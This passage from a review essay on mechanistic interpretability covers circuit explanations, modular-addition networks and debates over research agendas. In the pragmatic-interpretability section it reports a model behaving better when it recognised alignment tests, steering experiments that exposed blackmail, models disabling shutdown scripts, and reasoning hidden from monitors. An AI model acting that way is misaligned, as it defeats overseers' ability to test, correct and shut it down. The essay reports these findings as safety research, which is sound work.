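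Olah's favourite comparison for the benefits of understanding supports the same conclusion. He suggested that someone who had only seen bridges built by piling up wood might see nothing to worry about in a bigger one, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done so. But engineers can analyse a bridge before it is built because they know general mechanics, and they could not do it from a catalogue of old bridges, however detailed.

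### What makes an explanation good

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to state more exactly what the field is claiming. They require an explanation to be about the network itself and not, for example, the software around it. It must refer to things that really exist inside the network, make predictions that could turn out false, and trace a continuous chain of causes from start to finish. They contrast such a chain with statistical correlations and general laws, so an explanation can fully meet their definition without containing a law.

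They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The two small networks at the start of this report show the difference. An explanation of the network with a "both" feature gives the right outputs for the other network on all four training cases, but it gets that network's intermediate steps wrong.

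Explanatory faithfulness is worth pursuing only if people can follow an explanation's steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if it were false. ARC doesn't rely on this conjecture, because it wants explanations for a computer to use.

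Two explanations can both meet the definition and still contradict each other, as happened when two teams studied how a network did the same algorithmic task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Other virtues include simplicity, success on new data, appeal to general laws, and being hard to adjust when the evidence goes against you. Unification is a matter of connecting different observations. For two observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, they measure it by the average value of

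log₂ [P(x₁, x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose a network can continue repeated names and repeated numbers. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, it writes "Lovelace" the next time it sees "Ada". One explanation is that each ability has its own circuit, and another is that both share a circuit that finds where the current word last appeared and copies whatever came next. (Many language models contain parts that do roughly this, called induction heads.) Suppose that, under either explanation, each circuit has a 90% chance of forming in a newly trained network, and that the two separate circuits form independently.

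| | Two separate circuits | One shared circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new network can continue names | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it can continue numbers | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that it can do both | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Unification, in bits | 0 | 0.47 |

If the new network has both abilities, the two-circuit explanation scores 0.81 for accuracy, close to the shared-circuit explanation's 0.9. But it scores zero for unification, because you can't infer anything about one ability from the other. The shared-circuit explanation makes the riskier prediction that a network that can't continue names can't continue numbers either.

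Oddly, the formula would also give zero to an explanation that predicted every observation with certainty, because you could then learn nothing new about one observation from another. Newton's theory scores above zero for unifying the planets only if we leave something unknown, such as the mass of the Sun, which we can work out from one planet's orbit and apply to the others.

When Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded the field's methods, they gave circuit analysis good marks for accuracy and for tracing causes, but bad marks for unification and for general laws. Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time, and they don't usually prefer an explanation because it shares parts with an explanation of something else. Sparse autoencoders also got bad marks for unification and laws. Only the compact proofs described in the previous section got even a middling mark for laws. These grades are judgements,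 but they come from people who are trying to help the field.

Their diagnosis is close to the theory-first one. They ask whether counting and classifying all the features in a network is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved. They recommend looking for general principles, and they think fields that do so have tended to advance faster. Natural selection is one such principle. It explains patterns across millions of species, and Darwin worked it out without knowing the mechanism of inheritance.

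### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, still thinks the field should try to understand neural networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares two ways to find a bug in a program. You can print a value or two each time the program runs, or you can use a debugger to stop the program and inspect everything. Printing gives you a little information at a time, which may add up to a misleading picture. When you open the debugger, you often find that you had made several wrong assumptions without noticing. Gao thinks this kind of full inspection matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming against its developers.

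Gao's other reason, which MIRI could also have given, is that future AI will probably be very different from current models, so we should prefer knowledge that applies to both. Someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of knowing which changes would break it than someone who only adjusted it until it worked.

Gao says the field can measure its progress towards fully understanding a model. Researchers can test an account of a feature by using it to simulate when the feature would be active, putting the simulated activations into the network, and checking whether the network performs as well as before. They can test an account of a circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs that the account treats as equivalent, which should also leave performance unchanged. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests,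 so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also means that nobody in the field can yet claim full understanding of a language model by the field's own measures.

The weaker tests show progress. In 2022, researchers published a circuit that a small language model uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers between the heads. Gao's team has found circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity that contain only about half a dozen channels and neurons.

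The newer circuits also passed a harder ablation test. Researchers often replace everything outside a circuit with its average activation, and the result depends on which examples they average over. Suppose the task is to close quotation marks in computer code, and some neuron outside the circuit is active whenever the text is code. If researchers average over examples of the task, the neuron keeps its usual value, and they won't notice that the circuit depends on it. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of training text, which would have revealed such a dependence.

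However, Gao's team found these simpler circuits in new models trained from scratch with sparse connections, not in ordinary models. Gao thinks the method could probably be extended to existing models, but for now the comparison is partly between two kinds of network and partly between two levels of understanding.

Gao hopes to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use it to learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. If the same patterns kept appearing, researchers could use them as shortcuts. This is the most plausible route from describing individual cases to finding general regularities like Kepler's laws, though Gao admits that researchers may not be able to get all the way there.

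One reader thought that AI models contain more detail about the world than any human could hold in mind. The reader added that looking up the relevant details for each question would not be enough, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturned it. The reader also asked why the project should be called ambitious if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those of other methods. The reader still wanted the work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

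Another reader gave a reason to aim for deeper understanding anyway. If developers use a partial method to find signs of bad behaviour and then train the model until the signs disappear, they may teach it to hide them. Developers with a deeper understanding should be harder to fool, and they could correct the cause of the problem.

By late 2026, new evidence suggested that networks are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence for superposition. InceptionV1 was the image network that early researchers studied most, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to make sense. Cammarata blames this mainly on the network's design and on weak tools. When the design is improved in ordinary ways, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons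 in that layer are easy to interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion about language models by looking at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the Gospels, the fourth of which is attributed to John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

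These results make Olah's original plan of inspecting every neuron look much more practical, but they don't yet explain how all the neurons work together. They also mean that, six years after *Zoom In*, researchers are still revising what they consider a network's basic parts. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that even what should count as a circuit is unclear, and that this confusion is the real problem rather than a detail to sort out later. Soares would presumably see this as a call for deconfusion.

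### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) ask whether they are just giving up and answer "Maybe?" They have given up on complete reverse-engineering but think they can do more for safety without it.

They were disappointed by how little progress ambitious work had made, including their own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate for removed components, which makes ablation misleading. If a network's output is the larger of two activations and both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Models had also started to use tools and to reason at length before answering, and most existing methods worked poorly on this.

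Nanda and colleagues came to think that networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the structure but made little progress on the rest. Nanda and colleagues are willing to ignore the messy part or put bounds on how much it matters. The compact proofs showed that such bounds are hard to establish. A theory-first researcher would also worry that the dangerous behaviour might be in the part they ignore.

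Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic put through its alignment tests before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a method called steering. To steer a model, researchers can run it on two contrasting prompts, in this case differing in whether they suggest a test, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction v that roughly represents the idea of being tested. They then subtract some multiple of it from the model's activations h while the model works:

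new h = h − αv

When researchers partly suppressed the model's idea of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, whose best direction came from a single pair of prompts.

The 0% figure was clearly misleading, but 8% should not be taken as the true rate either. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misalignment that it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but don't think it happened. They also report that several other directions completely stopped the model from saying it was being tested but did not make it resort to blackmail. A model that has stopped mentioning a test may still be treating the situation as one, so the measured rate depends partly on which direction researchers choose.

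The case supports one of MIRI's main worries, since the model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, but it does not show that anyone understood why. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the work as using the model's internals for control rather than understanding. The case is evidence that developers can sometimes fix an urgent problem without understanding much.

Interpretability researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. A Google DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team told the model in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.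 In later tests by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini may not hold for other models.

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only while the model writes that reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. The team now wants to detect misaligned thinking that models don't express and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

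Nanda and colleagues, who take a pragmatic approach, want every project to succeed at some objective task, which can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. This is close to the ability to predict failures that Soares asked for. Nanda and colleagues hold projects on very small networks to a higher standard, because the quirks of those networks may not appear in the most advanced models. ARC takes nearly the opposite view, that researchers should fully understand a tiny network before expecting to explain a large one.

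### Can complex systems be read at all?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical of interpretability for years. He left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, and when Google DeepMind's team announced its new direction, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". In a 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that there is no reason to expect such systems to reduce to mechanisms people can read.

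A network with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 13 gigabytes of text in fifty years. A useful explanation would therefore have to leave out nearly everything, and if a network mostly stores a huge collection of separate facts, these omissions will sometimes make the explanation wrong.

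But Hendrycks's argument only counts against reading all the parts, and leaves open whether we can understand the whole. People can predict how a gas behaves without tracking every molecule, and Wentworth and Lorell are betting that something similar is true of minds. Hendrycks prefers to start from high-level concepts and look for how a network represents them, rather than building up from its smallest parts. His argument is therefore a much bigger problem for Olah's and Gao's hopes than for a general theory, although it gives no reason to think that anyone will find one.

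### Richard Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, a former safety researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI who now works on a theory of agency, objected to how Google DeepMind's team justified its choice. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that asking how each project will have an impact, and whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo felt that most of AI safety had given up on fundamental progress. In his view, MIRI and Christiano had at least known what they were aiming for, but newer researchers might abandon the goal without learning what it was.

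Rohin Shah replied that the "vast, vast majority" of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people don't believe that survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. Both points seem right, but they don't fully answer Ngo's. Most progress could be incremental even if the increments depended on a few theories that nobody could have planned. On the other hand, Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and the comparison leaves out the many people who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

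Ngo did not think that everyone would die without a deep theory, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50%. He most harshly criticized work that mainly aims to persuade politicians. He accepted that other researchers were trying to make models more aligned through engineering, but he wanted more of them to do science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, which he thought ambitious interpretability had been trying to do. He also said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. This is one of the warmest endorsements of interpretability from anyone who works on a theory of agency, though Ngo was endorsing the attempt rather than any particular finding.

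Shah found Ngo's views hard to reconcile. He expects the chance of success in a complicated situation to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a small improvement adds an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. An improvement that adds 2.5 percentage points when p is 50% adds only 0.1 when p is 1%. Someone who thinks the odds are fairly good should therefore expect ordinary engineering to help. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as when people can't tell which changes are improvements. This is partly what worries Ngo, who thinks engineering can easily do harm and that relying on it means relying on luck.

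They also disagreed about whether we need to know beforehand that a method will work. Ngo has come to regard such advance knowledge as a mark of real science. Shah thinks that work such as monitoring and interpreting models' reasoning could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, but that it might not let anyone know in advance that the problem was solved. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try would consider that a serious shortcoming.

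## Does an explanation of one network hold for others?

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In general, a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when you divide a + b by p. This has become a standard test task in interpretability, and researchers have trained networks on it in so many ways that they can check whether an explanation of one network holds for others. That makes it the best available test of the charge that interpretability is only natural history, a collection of descriptions without general principles.

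### Turning addition into rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. It became nearly perfect on the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

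Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle. For some whole number k, called a frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, and the network stores its sine and cosine. It can then get the angle for a + b from a standard identity,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Each candidate answer c receives the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

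This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p. For p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2, and the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
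| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.62, which is 0.38 below the right answer, so a little noise could produce a mistake. Adding the three frequencies widens that gap to 3.5. When p is 113, a single frequency is almost useless. A candidate 8 places from the right answer scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

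The evidence for this account is unusually good. Ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights between the neurons and the output with an error below 0.55%. A sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a single-frequency formula, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% without changing the accuracy. Removing all but the five frequencies from the output cut the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns instead raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

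The account also let Nanda and colleagues track the mechanism as it formed. It grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new pairs barely changed. But they could not have predicted when performance would improve. Also, 79 neurons still had no formula, which by ARC's standard would count against calling the network fully understood.

Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same method as the first, but one had the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another had 40, 44 and 53. The formula fits all five networks, even though none of the new ones has the first network's frequencies. It is therefore a regularity in Kepler's sense, because it holds for several cases without explaining why.

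### The pizza

The regularity depended on the network's design. A transformer's attention normally varies with the input, which gives the network a way to multiply two quantities, as the identity above requires. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, removed this way of multiplying from one network by holding its attention constant, and the network still learned to add modulo 59.

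Zhong and colleagues call the method with the angles the clock. Their second network seemed to do something else, which they call the pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that direction gives the sum, 4. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so it is enough to find out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The trouble comes with opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre itself, where all the slices meet. The score for a candidate c is now

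|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the example with p = 7 and k = 1, the new factor is 0.90 for the inputs 5 and 4, which are close together. For 5 and 1, it is only 0.22, and the right answer scores 0.08 higher than its neighbours.

Unlike the clock formula, the pizza formula implies that a network stripped down to one frequency should fail for particular differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues tested this, and accuracy fell to zero at those differences. Overall accuracy was 32.8% with one frequency and 91.4% with three. A standard transformer cut down in the same way showed no such pattern. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores at each frequency, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Soares asked for researchers who could find failures by reasoning, and predicting these failures is a modest example. However, they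 appeared only in the stripped-down copy of the network, because in the intact one the frequencies compensated for one another.

Zhong and colleagues also found a rule for predicting which method a network would use. As they gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. But by a strict measure, only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6% to 12%. No one had shown that either formula applied to the rest. In 2023 the natural conclusion was that even on a task this simple, an account of one network could be quite wrong about another with nearly the same design and the same training data.

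### Rival accounts of the same networks

Explanations of the same networks can also conflict. The numbers under modular addition form a group, which is a collection where any two members combine to give a member, one member changes nothing, and every member can be undone. The shuffles of a pack of cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is itself a shuffle.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the clock to groups in general. Mathematicians can represent the members of any finite group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two members. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Each group has a limited number of basic representations, called irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. On this account, a network multiplies the matrices for a and b and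 scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product. As with frequencies, the representations a network used varied with its random starting weights.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues analyzed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reported a different mechanism, based on cosets. One coset is the set of all shuffles that move the top card to third place. To find where two shuffles in a row send the top card, you only need to know where the first puts it and where the second moves a card from that place. Enough answers like this identify the combined shuffle without matrices. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider this a refutation of the claim that the matrix method is universal.

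Competent teams could disagree about this because the two kinds of mathematics overlap. Any pattern of activity that depends only on cosets can also be written in terms of representations, so a researcher looking for representations would find them in a network that used cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third mechanism, the ρ-set circuit, and turned that account into compact proofs. Such proofs are a sensible way to settle the dispute, because more faithful accounts should give better guarantees. But all three accounts are still descriptions, and none explains why training would produce its mechanism rather than one of the others.

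### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken and colleagues argue that networks that do modular addition differ mostly in superficial ways. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that fit the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, the numbers that fit the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

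Each frequency in a network gives a less precise clue of the same kind. In the table above, k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, while k = 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and show that both clocks and pizzas fit this description. Exact cosets are a special case of approximate cosets, so the description also connects modular addition to the findings about shuffles.

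This account is broad enough to cover every known case but specific enough to test. McCracken and colleagues prove that if neurons follow waves with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. For a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score, their formula gives five frequencies when p is 59 and nine when p is 5,900. When they trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. Researchers can therefore use the account to catalogue known networks and also to predict roughly how many frequencies a new one will use before anyone trains it.

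The account has two weaknesses as a law. McCracken and colleagues began with the exact theorem and loosened it after finding that networks often used frequencies that do not divide p, so the account was partly fitted to the data it explains. They also found an exception. A simple network with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs learns about p/2 frequencies, all that are available. A network with another layer or a trainable representation learns only a handful. They can produce this change at will but don't know why it happens.

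Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and disputed the clock itself. They modelled the total that reaches each first-layer neuron, before it sets negative values to zero, as

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + φ′)

The phases φ and φ′ set where each wave starts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons with a given frequency trace out a flat disc, as the pizza method requires. If the phases are independent, the neurons trace out the surface of a doughnut. The clock's circle is impossible in either case. The two phases were nearly equal in hundreds of trained networks, whether the networks used normal or constant attention. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock also contained the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that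 the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This supports the hope that explanations carry over, since networks that seemed to use different methods may share one. But it also casts doubt on part of the original explanation. The formula for the output still fits, and the ablations still show that the five frequencies matter, but the step where the two angles become one is now in question, after more than two years in which several kinds of evidence seemed to support it. Zhong and colleagues' networks also did differ. In one, the score of the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the two inputs were, and in the other it mostly didn't. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to cover. The description they share is enough for judging whether a network adds correctly, but predicting which inputs are likely to cause errors requires the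 details it leaves out.

### Deriving the waves

Nothing so far explains why training should produce waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them from the principle that training with a penalty on large weights favours the network with the biggest margin for the total size of its weights. A network's margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest-scoring wrong answer's. Larger weights make every gap between scores larger, so the fair comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size.

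To see how this leads to waves, take one neuron that adds a number u(a) for the first input to a number v(b) for the second, squares the total, and adds the result times w(c) to the score of each candidate c. The square is

u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b)

Averaged over all pairs of inputs, the terms u(a)² and v(b)² contribute nothing to the right answer, because one input alone gives no information about the sum. All the benefit comes from the product u(a)v(b). If u, v and w are written as sums of waves, the benefit splits into a separate piece for each frequency. When the phases line up, each piece is proportional to the product of that frequency's amplitudes in u, v and w. If the neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each amplitude is 1/√2 of what it would be with one frequency. Each product of three amplitudes is then about 0.35 of the single-frequency value, so the two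 frequencies together provide only 0.71 of the benefit. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, which is what researchers find in trained networks.

By the same principle, the whole network should use all three frequencies equally. Every single-frequency column in the table adds up to zero, so the six wrong answers average −1/6, and the right answer beats that average by 7/6 for any frequency or mixture of frequencies. The right answer can't beat the closest wrong answer by more than it beats the average one, so the margin is at most 7/6. Only an equal mixture of all three frequencies reaches this limit, because only then do all the wrong answers score the same.

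This is the first result in the story that resembles Newton's more than Kepler's, because someone could have derived it without examining a trained network. It correctly describes simple networks with one hidden layer, which do learn every frequency. It is wrong about Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which used five frequencies out of 56, but that network falls outside its assumptions. The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs, while ordinary ones set negative values to zero, and a penalty that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of the standard squares. It also describes the best possible network without proving that training will find it.

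### Reading the frequencies off the starting weights

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the training process itself. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, yet after training nearly all of them contain just one. For a given frequency in a given neuron, let α be the height of the wave in the incoming weights, β its height in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. While the weights are small,

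rate of change of α ≈ 2pαβ cos D

rate of change of β ≈ pα² cos D

The mismatch D meanwhile shrinks towards zero. Each frequency grows independently, and grows faster the larger it is, so small initial differences become large. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron both have aligned phases and one starts out 10% larger. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. The frequency that ends up dominating began with relatively large waves and a small mismatch.

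In principle, then, a researcher could predict from a neuron's random starting weights which frequency it will have learned by the end of training, whereas Nanda and colleagues could only list the frequencies afterwards. The researcher would understand why a network turns out as it does, and that understanding would also apply to networks that do not exist yet.

He and colleagues' account of the finished network also has surprising consequences. If the network has plenty of neurons with evenly spread phases, the wrong answers with the highest scores should be 2a and 2b. For p = 23, a = 3 and b = 10, the right answer is 13, and the closest wrong ones should be 6 and 20. The account also explains why the network can still work when the neurons' function is changed after training. He and colleagues trained a network whose neurons computed max(0, z), then replaced this function with z² or the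 absolute value of z, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With z or z³ it fell to about 4%, the same as guessing. Because the phases are evenly spread, the part of each neuron's output that changes sign with z cancels out across the network. With z or z³, that part is the entire output, so all of it cancels.

The proofs cover only networks whose neurons square their inputs, which start with very small weights and train on every possible pair, and they deal mainly with the early part of training. He and colleagues' proof that one frequency comes to dominate also assumes that all the frequencies start at the same height, so that only the mismatch matters. Other researchers are trying to cover more cases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses similar tools to analyse training on any finite group. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes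 a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues that certain networks must contain irreducible representations if their output stays the same whenever a member of the group shifts their input. But Levine says that, for group operations in general, which representations training selects is "still something we discover after the fact", and he lists predicting their probabilities as an open problem.

Researchers studying modular addition started with one network, found a pattern that held across several, learned where it broke down, and derived parts of it from how training works. The charge that this work is natural history therefore no longer fits. Wentworth asked for claims that people can test on many systems and theorems that extend those claims to new ones, and this research has begun to supply both. But its laws cover only one family of tasks and mostly very small networks.

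### The mathematics was already known

A sceptic could reply that researchers succeeded with modular addition because they chose a task whose mathematics, the theory of waves on a circle and of group representations, had been worked out long before. Nobody has a comparable theory of writing a persuasive letter or planning a deception.

The objection is decisive for one of Soares's tests, which requires hand-written programs that do things nobody knew how to program. The pizza method was new, and Zhong and colleagues wrote it out step by step, but it performs modular addition, which programmers could already do in one line of code. None of the work on group operations passes the test either, since combining two shuffles is also easy to program.

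The objection is weaker as an argument that the findings are not real understanding. Greek geometers studied ellipses some 1,800 years before Kepler found that Mars moves in one, and that doesn't make his discovery less impressive. Researchers also couldn't learn from the textbooks which method a network uses. Nanda and colleagues started from periodic patterns in the weights that surprised them, and later teams disagreed about the mechanism even though they all knew the same mathematics. McCracken and colleagues see the questions still open on such a well-understood task as a sign that the field urgently needs better tools.

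Known mathematics may also have made the theories look more complete than they are. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that He and colleagues describe the weights in terms of waves from the outset, which assumes waves are the right description. Training doesn't have to discover waves just because they can solve the task. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data. If this works, it could matter well beyond arithmetic, because researchers can calculate statistics for data whose structure nobody understands.

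Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tested more directly how much an investigator could learn from a network about mathematics that is not in any textbook. They trained networks to predict group operations, then searched their internals for basic facts about the groups. They found hints that the networks had captured that a + b equals b + a. Simple classifiers could also pick out the members of certain smaller groups within the larger one, although the training data never labelled them. But the researchers could not extract the identity element, the member that changes nothing when combined with any other, such as 0 in modular addition.

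## Are explanations of language models complete and unique?

Researchers who study modular addition know what the network should compute, and they can check an explanation on every possible input. Neither is possible with language models, so researchers have to choose one narrow behaviour, collect examples of it and set the rest of the model aside. Their explanation may leave out something important. It may also be one of many that fit the evidence equally well, a problem statisticians call a lack of identifiability.

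### The indirect-object circuit

Leo Gao compares newer circuits with one that was for years the most studied in any language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to do this is to list the names so far, discard any that has appeared twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the heads do roughly this.

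They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced the signal from one head with the signal it sends on a sentence with different names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. In the mechanism they found, several heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. Four more heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output. This process depends more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself.

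If the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues found this failure by reasoning from a mechanism, which is what Soares asked for in 2023. But they admit that somebody could have found it without the circuit, and some heads responded to the extra "Mary" in ways their analysis did not cover.

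### What the faithfulness score measures

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. On average, GPT-2 small scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, making the right name about 35 times as likely. To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside it with that head's average activation on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The gap between the two names' scores fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap, which is its faithfulness score.

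The score does not measure what the layers between the heads contribute, because Wang and colleagues left those layers running throughout. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. These later layers therefore do something essential that the circuit does not explain.

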